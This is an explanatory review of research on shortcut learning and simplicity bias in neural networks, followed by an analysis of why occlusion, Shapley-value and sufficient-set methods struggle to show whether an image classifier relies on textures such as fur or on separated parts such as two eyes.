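In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020) made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class had a zero above a car, and images in the other had a one above a truck. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images and then randomised each half of the test images in turn. They repeated this with two other pairings of digits and photographs.

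| Network | AUC, images unchanged | AUC after randomising the photograph | AUC after randomising the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.51 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |

The photographs contained enough information for GoogLeNet to tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits. Shah and colleagues also plotted the raw scores for one class, and the distribution looked essentially the same after they randomised the photographs.

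This is the strongest evidence for exclusive use from these experiments, and the last column matters most. After the digits are randomised, the photographs still match the labels. If the photographs contributed even a little to the score, they would determine the order of images with the same digit, and the AUC would rise well above 0.5, as it does for the weighted network. (Shah and colleagues define AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, but it would rise too.) Real scores also vary among images with the same digit because handwriting varies, and this could hide a very small contribution from the photographs. The reported averages are all between 0.50 and 0.54, and the excess over 0.50 might come from the photographs or be an artefact of the measure.

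The same researchers also used artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A "linear" feature needs one, and a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes occupy five alternating bands, needs four. Networks trained on one linear feature and many 5-slab features relied on the linear one. Even when there were 249 of the 5-slab features, randomising all of them at once left the AUC at 1.0. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the 5-slab features, so neither network size nor the amount of data had prevented the earlier networks from learning them.

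The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while any one of several 7-slab features allowed 100%. The trained networks scored 94% to 95% on new data, and randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. They scored 98% or more on their training data, which is higher than the linear feature alone allows, so they had presumably memorised the training examples that it misclassifies, as networks do in the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li.

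In that theory, averaging several networks recovers the features that each one missed. Shah and colleagues averaged independently trained networks, but the combined model still did not use any of the complex features. When one feature is much simpler than the rest, every network learns that feature, so averaging them recovers no others.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result with the stacked images but narrowed its meaning. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also combined digits with photographs, and found that longer training did not reduce the reliance on digits. Yunis did reduce it by training networks in several rounds with projected gradient descent, which restricts how the weights can change. Probes could read the class of the photograph from the middle layers much better in networks from later rounds. The neglect of the photographs therefore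 comes from standard training and is not a property of neural networks in general. But in a test of how well the learned features transferred to new data, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups of ordinary ones.

### What makes a feature win

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen asked which of two equally predictive features a network represents. They drew 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In some training sets, shape and colour always went together (every triangle was red, for example), so either feature gave the label. In others, shape and texture always went together. After training, they used linear probes to read each feature from the network's activations.

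Colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The same order held in untrained networks with random weights, so training seems to have amplified differences that were already there. In some layers, training made the losing feature harder to read.

These probes measure whether a network represents a feature, not whether the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen note that features a network does not use are often still partly decodable, which is evidence against the strict claim that networks learn only a few features.

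In a second experiment, the researchers did measure which features the network used. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first half contained an easy feature, which was a linear function of the bits, and the second half contained a hard one, which was a non-linear function (an exclusive-or). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They measured the network's reliance on each feature by testing it on data where the other didn't predict the label. The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, which gives some support to the claim about learning, though the training set had only 256 examples.

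The order in which networks preferred colour, shape and texture depended on how the images were drawn. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) used ten features: four colours, three shapes and three textures. They trained networks on classes defined by pairs of these features, then tested them on every pair, including pairs whose features belonged to different classes. When the two features belonged to different classes, the networks usually chose the class of the feature that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the ranking, and at equal sizes the networks showed no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. Networks also chose a feature's class less often when the feature varied more within that class or was missing from some of its images.

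### When the worse feature wins

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separated two properties that earlier experiments had tended to mix: how often a feature indicates the correct label (predictivity) and how easily a network can extract it (availability). They generated inputs from two noisy features, a "core" feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that they made more available by making it larger in the input.

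Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because combining two imperfect features can be better than using one. The researchers therefore compared each network's answers with those of the statistically best classifier on an evenly spaced grid of 900 inputs, and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as bias. Networks favoured the more available feature when both were equally predictive. They also favoured a shortcut 64 times as large as the core feature, even though the shortcut was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased. A ResNet-18 showed the same bias on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, favouring the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable guide.

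They also derived a theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Its approximate form predicts that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's size in the input and *μ* is how far apart the two classes are on it. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The theory predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its strength, because the difference between the two sensitivities appears only in a ninth derivative.

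Linear networks have no such bias in this theory, and had little in the experiments. This is consistent with the linear example in which one feature contributed 16 times as much as the other. The features in that example always agreed, so no training example could correct the imbalance, whereas here each feature is sometimes wrong.

None of these results shows that a network relies exclusively on one feature. A positive bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than it should, but it may still use the core feature.

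### Hard features and more data

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used the same two properties to compare an MLP, a plain network in which each layer's units connect to all the units of the next, with a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each feature was a string of *d* bits, about half of which were relevant, and its value depended on whether an odd number of the relevant bits were 1. A network has to find all the relevant bits, which is hard because no smaller group of them helps predict the feature's value. Longer strings make a feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

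In one set of experiments, an 8-bit feature was right 85% of the time, while a second feature ranged from 6 to 12 bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case. This suggests that the preference for an easy but worse feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment depended partly on the small training set, as the compression theory of Marty and colleagues would predict.

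More data doesn't always help, though. Shah and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples, and their networks still relied on the worse feature. Shah's features differed much more in difficulty than Paren's, since one of them needed only a single threshold, whereas all of Paren's were non-linear.

In a harder test, Paren combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with a strong one that was always right. If the weak features make independent errors, a majority vote is right only 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the strong feature when it had 10 bits or more, so they must have memorised much of the training set. When Paren prevented memorisation by supplying new examples at every step, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse. In general, the transformers did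 better with unreliable features and the MLPs with long ones.

The comparison between the two is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and Paren trained them with different settings. Paren also used accuracy to infer which features the networks relied on. High accuracy on new data shows that a network used the strong feature, since it could not have scored so highly otherwise, but does not show that it ignored the weak ones.

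### A league table of text features

A study from August 2026 ran contests between 37 features of text in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Some of the features were obvious on the surface, such as language, capital letters or the presence of code. Others concerned style or content, such as confidence, emotional tone and whether the passage made false claims. Each feature had two values, so two features formed a two-by-two grid:

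| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Test only |
| English | Test only | Training, class Y |

The researchers could build this grid for 663 pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both possible ways (for example, Spanish code against English prose, and Spanish prose against English code), which made 1,326 contests. Other language models wrote and checked the passages.

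They built classifiers in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they trained the whole model to answer X or Y when a prompt asked for a passage's category. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over the passage. Such a probe tests how easily a classifier can pick up a shortcut from an existing representation, not how the representation developed, as *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* says of a similar method.

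For each contest, the researchers measured how strongly the classifier favoured one feature over the other on the two test-only kinds of passage. They expressed this in log-odds and averaged it over the two. A margin of 6 nats corresponds to odds of about 400 to 1. They then gave each feature a single strength, much like a chess rating, so that the predicted margin between features A and B was

margin = *s*(A) − *s*(B).

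To test these ratings, they left out one pair at a time, fitted the ratings to all the other pairs and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When feature A beat feature B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. The rank correlation between the two methods' orderings was only moderate, at 0.63. Each method gave a similar order in four other language models.

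When the prompt named a feature, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many figures they contained, the fine-tuned model usually relied more on that feature, though it relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. The probes' results hardly changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected the model's activations on it. Naming a feature seems to change how the model answers but not how it represents the passage.

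The ratings also have exceptions. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage and so used neither feature. For some pairs, the feature the model learned depended on how the training data combined them. A model trained to tell happy, confident passages from sad, hedged ones learned to use mood, but one trained to tell sad, confident passages from happy, hedged ones learned to use confidence.

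The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers were most concerned about the passages, which they had only spot-checked.

### Why a winner need not be the only feature in use

A simple model of the probe shows how a feature can lose every contest and still affect the score. Suppose one feature shifts the activations by +**u** or −**u** and another shifts them by +**v** or −**v**. The training classes are then centred on **u** + **v** and −**u** − **v**, and a strongly regularised linear probe points roughly along **u** + **v**. On a passage where the features conflict, with activations **u** − **v**, its score is

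(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|².

The feature with the larger shift therefore wins. This fits the study's finding that, for probes, the size of a feature's shift predicted its strength well. If **u** and **v** are at right angles, with lengths 4 and 1, the score is 17 when the features agree and 15 when they conflict. The stronger feature wins easily, but the weaker one still changes the score by 2.

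Fine-tuned models may not behave like this. The margin between two features would also depend on both if they competed only during training and the final model ignored the losing one. But there is some evidence that the losing feature still affected the fine-tuned models. When the researchers made it more intense, for instance by filling a passage with outrageous lies, these models moved towards it by about 3.7 nats on average, while the probes moved by only about 0.2.

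If language beats code, an experimenter can use the same grid to test directly whether the model still uses code, by comparing the scores for Spanish code with those for Spanish prose, and English code with English prose. Any difference would show that it does, provided that the passages differ in nothing else. The result would support exclusive use of language only if both differences were zero. The average over the two conflict cells can't distinguish these two cases, because a margin of 6 nats is compatible with both.

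### Constructed data and photographs

Even a null result from such a test might not carry over to ordinary data. Shah and colleagues put the digit and the photograph in separate halves of the image, made the digit predict the label perfectly, and chose a photograph that was much harder to classify. Each of these choices makes it easier for a network to ignore the photograph. Morwani and colleagues point out that researchers used partly artificial images because they had no general definition of a feature, and features are easy to define in such images. In an ordinary picture of a cat, the fur, outline and background overlap, and none of them is always visible or reliable.

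Hermann and colleagues used more realistic images from Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds in front of land or water. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify the birds and varied how often the background matched the bird. The bird itself indicated the correct label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds fell sharply, much further than it would have for the statistically best classifier. Accuracy on these pictures improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. The network therefore relied heavily on the background, but less so when the background was smaller or had no colour.

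Training on ordinary photographs also favors combining features. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compared networks trained on ImageNet and concluded that using shape and texture together improves accuracy on images like those in the training set. In the experiment with stacked images, the digits alone were enough to classify every image, so using the photographs too would not have improved accuracy.

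## Why occlusion cannot isolate textures and separated parts

Shah and colleagues could swap the photographs in their stacked images without changing the digits because each had its own half of the picture. An ordinary photograph of a cat isn't divided this way, so researchers usually test what a classifier uses by occlusion, which means covering part of the picture and measuring how much the score falls. This works well for an object or part that sits in one place, but badly for fur, which covers most of the cat, and for features that depend on separated parts.

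### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a network trained on ImageNet was identifying the object in a photograph or just using its surroundings. They covered parts of the photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. With details from *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the procedure is as follows:

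1. Run the network on the intact picture and record its score for the correct label.
2. Cover one square region with grey and run the network again.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one and write the difference at the square's position.
4. Move the square by a fixed step, from left to right and top to bottom, and repeat until it has crossed the whole picture.

The resulting grid of numbers is a saliency map, a picture that marks each region of the input by its estimated importance to the output. In the notation of Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, the importance of patch *i* is

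*R*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with patch *i* masked),

where *x* is the picture and *f* is the score. The value is negative if covering the patch raises the score. *Grad-CAM* (2016) suggests that such patches may contain evidence for a competing label, as a dog might when the label in question is "tiger cat".

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a pomeranian and a ball. The network labelled it "pomeranian" for most positions of the occluding square, but that label's probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball visible, the label changed to "tennis ball". The network was therefore responding to the dog and not only to the background. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in a late layer responded to text on the bodywork, yet the probability of the correct label was most sensitive to a wheel. The strong internal response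 to the text did not mean that the label depended on it, so occlusion was the better test in that case.

To read these numbers as the importance of a feature, an experimenter has to assume four things:

- The feature lies within one patch.
- Covering the patch removes the feature and nothing else.
- The filling is neutral, so the network treats a grey square as missing information.
- A drop of zero means that the network does not use the feature.

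A dog's face in the middle of a photograph satisfies these assumptions fairly well. A dog's coat does not.

### A cat with twelve patches of fur

Suppose we divide a photograph of a cat into a 4-by-4 grid of patches. The four corner patches show background, and the other twelve contain fur. One of those twelve also contains both ears. Let *n* be the number of fur patches still visible, and let the network's response to fur be *F* = min(1, *n*/3), so that three patches are enough for a full response. The response to ears, *E*, is 1 if the ear patch is visible and 0 if it isn't.

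Covering any one patch leaves at least eleven patches of fur, so *F* stays at 1. The table shows the occlusion maps for five networks that combine *F* and *E* in different ways.

| Network | Score | Drop at the ear patch | Drop at any other patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur alone | *F* | 0 | 0 |
| Fur or ears | max(*F*, *E*) | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fur | 0.9*F* + 0.1*E* | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fur and ears together | min(*F*, *E*) | 1 | 0 |
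| Ears alone | *E* | 1 | 0 |

The network that uses only fur and the network that accepts either fur or ears both have blank occlusion maps, even though only the second would recognise a cat whose coat was out of focus. An experimenter who assumed that a network doesn't use a patch if covering it doesn't lower the score would conclude that neither network uses anything in the picture.

The occlusion map of the "mostly fur" network is more misleading than a blank one. Fur accounts for nine tenths of the network's score, but the score drops only when the patch with the ears is covered. The network that needs both fur and ears together has the same map as the network that ignores fur. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a typical saliency map that highlights a cat's ears, from which a reader concludes that the ears matter most to the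 network. That reader would see the ears highlighted for three of these five networks, and for two of the three the conclusion would leave out the fur, on which the score also depends.

Occlusion is therefore biased towards small, localised features such as ears. The fur response *F* doesn't fall until an experimenter has covered ten of the twelve fur patches, when it drops to 0.67. Covering that many patches also hides most of the cat's outline, so a network that recognised cats by their outline would probably lose much of its score too.

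### When every patch of fur counts

The fur response may not level off at three patches. If it is *n*/12 instead, covering any fur patch lowers the score of the "fur alone" network by 1/12, or about 0.083, while covering a corner leaves the score unchanged. The occlusion map is then no longer blank and shows the shape of the cat.

A reader could easily take this map as evidence that the network relies on the cat's shape, and a drop at the four central patches would not rule that out. These patches contain fur and none of the cat's outline, which passes through the eight outer fur patches. But covering one with a grey square also hides internal contours, such as the edge of a leg, and adds four straight edges. A network that uses shape could respond to either change.

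Whether the map is blank or cat-shaped may depend on which number the experimenter records. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that many modern image classifiers end by averaging their activations over all locations and applying a linear function to the average. The score for a label is then exactly the average of the scores that the same function gives at each location. If fur raises the local scores wherever it appears, the overall score should depend on the amount of visible fur, roughly as in the *n*/12 case. (The match is only rough, because each location's activations also depend on neighbouring parts of the picture.)

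Covering a patch can change the margin while barely changing the probability. Suppose there are two labels and each visible fur patch adds 1 to the margin in favour of "cat". With all twelve patches visible, the probability of "cat" is 0.99999. Covering one patch lowers the margin from 12 to 11 but lowers the probability by only about 0.00001. The probability is still 0.95 with three patches visible and 0.88 with two. Covering one patch at a time therefore produces a cat-shaped map of margin changes and an almost blank map of probability changes for the same network. Recording margins reveals the effect of covering fur, but the experimenter still cannot tell whether the network relies on fur or on shape.

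### Fur and outline share the same pixels

An occlusion mask selects locations in an image. A cat's fur and outline are properties of the same locations, so no mask can remove the fur and leave the outline unchanged.

Even masks that seem close to separating shape from texture change both together. A mask cut exactly to the cat's outline removes all the fur but leaves a cat silhouette with a flat grey texture that no cat has. A mask covering everything except the four central patches removes the animal's outline and leaves plenty of fur, but that fur now has the outline of a square. Separating the two properties requires a different kind of test, one that changes the fur across the whole animal without moving its edges.

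Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, criticise saliency maps in general for the same reason. The maps show which pixels matter, but not whether they matter because of their colour, their texture or the object they belong to. Their simplest demonstration used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit. A small network reached nearly 100% accuracy, and Hinns and Martens showed that it relied on colour by changing the whole background to the colour of the next digit. Covering part of the image with a small grey square would have left most of the background in its original colour. Even a drop in the score would not have shown whether the network was responding to the colour or to the shape of the background around the digit.

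### Two eyes

Occlusion has a similar problem with features in separate places. Suppose a network recognises a face from its eyes, and an experimenter covers first one eye and then the other. The table gives the drop in score for four possible networks that each score 1 on the intact face.

| What the network uses | Cover the left eye | Cover the right eye | Cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
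| Each eye adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both eyes are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The distance between the eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When either eye is enough, the single-patch map is blank, for the same reason that removing one feature at a time revealed nothing about the max network. Covering both eyes fixes this, but it can't distinguish the last two rows, which are identical in every column. A network that only detects two eyes uses two local parts, while a network that measures the distance between them uses their arrangement, which is part of shape. Both fail when one eye is hidden. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to move an eye slightly, keeping both visible, and see whether the score changed.

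Zeiler and Fergus's experiment on dog faces shows why a drop of zero is hard to interpret. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye, the right eye or the nose in each. For each pair of dogs, they counted how often covering the same part raised one of the network's internal activations for one dog and lowered it for the other. In the fifth layer, the average disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts, so hiding an eye affected the activations fairly consistently across dogs. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random parts. The experiment used only five dogs and did not measure the effect on the label. But the fifth-layer result suggests that a network can respond systematically to an eye even if covering that eye leaves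 the final score unchanged.

Some evidence also suggests that whole objects and their surroundings can be redundant. Karjauv covered the labelled object in ImageNet photographs with a solid box and applied each network's final layer at every location. For "basketball", three transformer-based networks still predicted the label somewhere in the background in 96% to 98% of the pictures. When he inspected the pictures, these predictions often seemed to coincide with players and the court. However, basketball was one of several classes he chose because they were extreme. Across all classes, the figure was between 25% and 38%, depending on the network. For basketball, at least, the surroundings seem to be enough for the prediction, so covering only the ball could easily make it look irrelevant.

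### What the mask adds to the picture

The grey square removes part of the image, but it also adds a flat patch with sharp edges, which few photographs in the training set contain. The measured drop therefore includes the network's reaction to this patch.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed more and more 16-by-16-pixel squares from each picture until nothing remained. They measured a ResNet-50's accuracy at every stage and took the average, then repeated the test with their own method, layer masking. This method restricts the computation at each layer to the visible region and extends the image smoothly at the edge of the hole, so the network never processes a large grey area.

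| Order in which squares disappear | Average accuracy, grey squares | Average accuracy, layer masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important first | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least important first | 0.621 | 0.703 |

When grey squares were used to remove parts of the picture, removing random parts did more damage than removing the most important parts first. The opposite should happen if the squares only take information away. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes, whereas the important regions tend to be next to each other. With layer masking, removing the most important parts first did more damage, as expected. This is good evidence that grey squares can distort the measurement, though a single square in an otherwise intact picture should distort it much less than a hundred scattered ones.

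The outline of the mask can also reveal the label, because a mask that precisely covers a pair of sunglasses is itself shaped like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into quarters and swapped the quarters between opposite corners of the picture. The rearranged mask covered the same area but had no recognisable outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, networks kept more of their accuracy under a black or grey object-shaped mask than the layer masking results would suggest. For T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher with the whole shirt covered than with the rearranged mask, which left parts of the shirt visible.

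If the network still gives the right label despite such a mask, this may show that it can use the object's outline, rather than that it had been using the background all along. The mask's colour may also have helped by resembling the original object, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey. The colour can also favour the wrong label. With black masks, the network frequently mistook the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for the black grouse.

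Karjauv found another reaction to a mask in a photograph of a garden spider on its web. A ResNet-50 applied at each location labelled the web "spider web" and the animal "garden spider". When he covered the spider with a mask, parts of the web changed to "garden spider". To test whether the network was using the web as a substitute for the missing spider, Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator, and the web kept its correct label. When he put the same mask on the picture without a spider, parts of the web changed to "garden spider" again. Changing the colour of the mask made no difference. The mask had therefore caused the change, although this was only one picture, and the label for the whole picture remained "garden spider" with and without the mask.

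Researchers have tried filling the hole with something other than a grey square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* mentions a patch of random pixels, and Hinns and Martens discuss blurring, which may barely change snow or still water but changes fur considerably. Samek and colleagues mention using a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content, but Balasubramanian and Feizi note that the model may put back what the experimenter wanted to remove. For example, given an image of a dog with its snout removed, the model is quite likely to generate another snout.

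A good generative model would likewise fill a masked square in the middle of a cat with more fur. Even a perfectly neutral filling would leave eleven other patches of fur in the picture, so better masks solve the problem of artefacts but don't help isolate textures.

### Cues spread over a whole region

Textures are one case of a wider problem with saliency maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a cue added to the pictures of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

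The researchers then made saliency maps with four gradient-based methods, which estimate how the score would respond to small changes in each pixel. The maps generally marked the tag and the stripes when the picture contained them, but none of the methods reliably indicated the blur. Unlike the tag, which has a definite place in the picture, the blur is a property of the whole background. A map can highlight the background, but it cannot show that the background's sharpness is what matters.

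This supports the argument about textures only indirectly, since Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion. Occlusion would probably have similar trouble, because covering one square of a blurred background leaves the rest of it blurred. The maps also often marked the tag in networks that did not rely on it, so a mark on the tag was weak evidence that the network used it.

People did not find the maps much more helpful. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, and warned only some of them about possible misleading cues. None of the explanations led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the faulty networks, and only one method did so for those who were warned. That method required the user to supply examples of the suspected cue.

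Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. One of their cues was random noise added to every pixel, which has no location. They trained 100 networks that relied on the noise and 100 that did not, and made maps with Integrated Gradients, one of the four methods that Adebayo and colleagues had tested. Using maps from 70 networks of each kind, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. On maps from the remaining networks, it was right 72% of the time for one collection of simple images and 99% for another, where guessing would give 50%. In the second collection, it did almost as well on maps of noise-free pictures from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

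So a cue without a location can still leave traces in a saliency map. But the classifier needed maps from many networks known to rely on the cue before it could recognise those traces. Someone who can train such networks already suspects the cue and could add it to a picture to see how the score changes. The traces may also reflect other effects of training on noisy images, so they do not show how much a particular prediction depended on the noise.

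Cardozo and colleagues also criticised Adebayo and colleagues for scoring the maps by their visual similarity to an ideal map. In a simulated test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on this measure, and perfect maps scored 1.000. This casts doubt on the exact similarity figures but does not affect the study with 200 participants.

### Larger squares

A natural reply is that the squares are too small. If one patch leaves plenty of fur, the experimenter can use a bigger square.

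In the cat example, this fails for every size short of the whole picture. A square of 2 by 2 patches hides at most four patches of fur and leaves at least eight. A square of 3 by 3 patches covers more than half of the picture, but it always includes exactly one background corner, so it hides eight patches of fur and leaves four. The network needs only three for a full response, so the map is blank for both sizes, as it is for single patches. The next size covers the whole picture, so the score falls for any network that uses the picture at all.

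If every patch counts equally, larger squares produce larger drops. A 3 by 3 square lowers the "fur alone" score by 0.67, but it does so in all four possible positions, so the map no longer shows location. Each position also hides half of the outline.

Larger squares help more with the eyes. A square wide enough to cover both will reveal a network that can rely on either eye alone. But it will also cover the bridge of the nose and part of the forehead, so the experimenter has to rule those out separately. A single square covering parts at opposite ends of an animal, such as a head and a tail, would also have to cover nearly everything between them. Covering separate regions at the same time avoids this, but requires testing many more combinations.

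Researchers have often chosen the size of the occluding square for other reasons. *Grad-CAM* compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommends 35 as a compromise between sharp results and smooth ones. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common size for these networks, a 35-pixel square covers about 2% of the area and a 90-pixel square about 16%. In a close-up of a cat, either square would leave most of the coat visible.

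### What a drop in the score can establish

Occlusion remains a good test for some questions, including the one that Zeiler and Fergus asked. For example, it can test the claim that a network recognises cows by grass alone. An experimenter covers the cow's head, where there is no grass, and separately covers an equally large square of sky. If the score falls only when the head is covered, and this holds with several different fillings for the square, then the network almost certainly uses something about the head, and the claim is false. The result doesn't show whether the network uses the head's colour, texture or shape, but refuting the claim doesn't require knowing this.

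A blank saliency map cannot show whether a network uses only fur, and neither can a cat-shaped one, because both are also consistent with networks that use other features. Leavitt and Morcos use the term "false negative" for cases where a saliency method gives no weight to a feature the network depends on, and they urge researchers to say in advance which results would count against a hypothesis.

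Comparing the effects of covering different patches can sometimes reveal more. Suppose the "mostly fur" network instead has a fur response of *n*/12, and we record its raw score. Covering an ordinary fur patch lowers the score by 0.075, while covering the ear patch lowers it by 0.175. If the two patches contain the same amount of fur and of outline, the extra 0.1 must come from something else in the ear patch, so the network does not use fur alone. The remaining 0.9 of the score might come from the fur, the outline or a mixture of the two, and covering patches with grey squares cannot show which.

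## Masking many regions at once

Covering several patches together partly solves the problem with the cat's fur. The table shows the score under two masks for each of the five networks from the cat example. In that example's 4-by-4 grid, any three of the twelve fur patches give the full fur response *F*, and one of the twelve also shows the ears (*E*).

| Network | Score | Ear patch covered | Other eleven fur patches covered |
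|---|---|---|---|
| Fur alone | *F* | 1 | 0.33 |
| Fur or ears | max(*F*, *E*) | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly fur | 0.9*F* + 0.1*E* | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fur and ears together | min(*F*, *E*) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ears alone | *E* | 0 | 1 |

These two masks distinguish all five networks, including the first two, whose single-patch maps were both blank. But we chose the masks knowing where the fur was and how each network might use it. Without that knowledge, an experimenter would have to try every combination. Each of the 16 patches is either visible or covered, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 masks. At 1,000 images a second, testing them all takes about a minute. A 7-by-7 grid has 2⁴⁹ masks, which would take about 18,000 years to test.

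Researchers avoid this problem either by averaging each patch's effect over a sample of masks or by searching for a small set of patches that is enough for the network to give the same answer.

### Averaging over masks

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, measures a patch's average contribution. Start with a blank picture, uncover the patches one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score rises when patch *i* appears. The Shapley value of patch *i* is the average rise over all possible orders:

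φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of patches, *f*(*S*) is the score when only the patches in *S* are visible, and the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The values of all the patches add up to the difference between the scores for the full picture and the blank one. If those two scores differ, at least one patch on the map must have a nonzero value.

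*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) lists two popular tools of this kind: SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image.

In the "fur alone" network, each fur patch has a Shapley value of 1/12, so the map shows the whole cat. In the "fur or ears" network, the ear patch has a value of 1/6 and every other fur patch 5/66. A network with the score (10/11)*F* + (1/11)*E* has exactly the same values, but with only the ear patch visible, it scores 0.39 while the "fur or ears" network scores 1. Because Shapley values are averages over many masks, they can't show whether two features can replace each other or add up.

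Another difficulty with random masking is that the result depends on how much the masks cover. Suppose we compare the "fur alone" network's average score when a given fur patch is visible with its average score when that patch is covered. If each of the other patches is visible half the time, the difference is only 0.01, because at least three other fur patches are nearly always visible. If each is visible a tenth of the time, the difference is 0.30.

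### Searching for a small set that is enough

A sufficient set is a set of pixels or patches that keeps the network's answer when everything else is masked. It is minimal if nothing can be dropped from it. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, find such sets by backward selection:

1. Choose a threshold that the score must reach, and start with the whole picture visible.
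2. Try covering each visible patch in turn. Permanently cover the one whose loss leaves the highest score, and write it down.
3. Repeat step 2 until every patch is covered.
4. Go back through the list from the end, uncovering the last patch first, until the score reaches the threshold. The visible patches form the first sufficient set.
5. Cover that set for good. If the remaining patches still reach the threshold together, repeat the search on them to find a second set, and continue until they no longer do.

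On a 4-by-4 grid, steps 2 and 3 take 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 runs of the network. The search continues after the score falls below the threshold, because the score can recover when more patches disappear.

Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single patch from one of these sets takes the score below the threshold. The sets are only approximately minimal, because removing two patches might not take the score below the threshold, and a smaller set may exist elsewhere.

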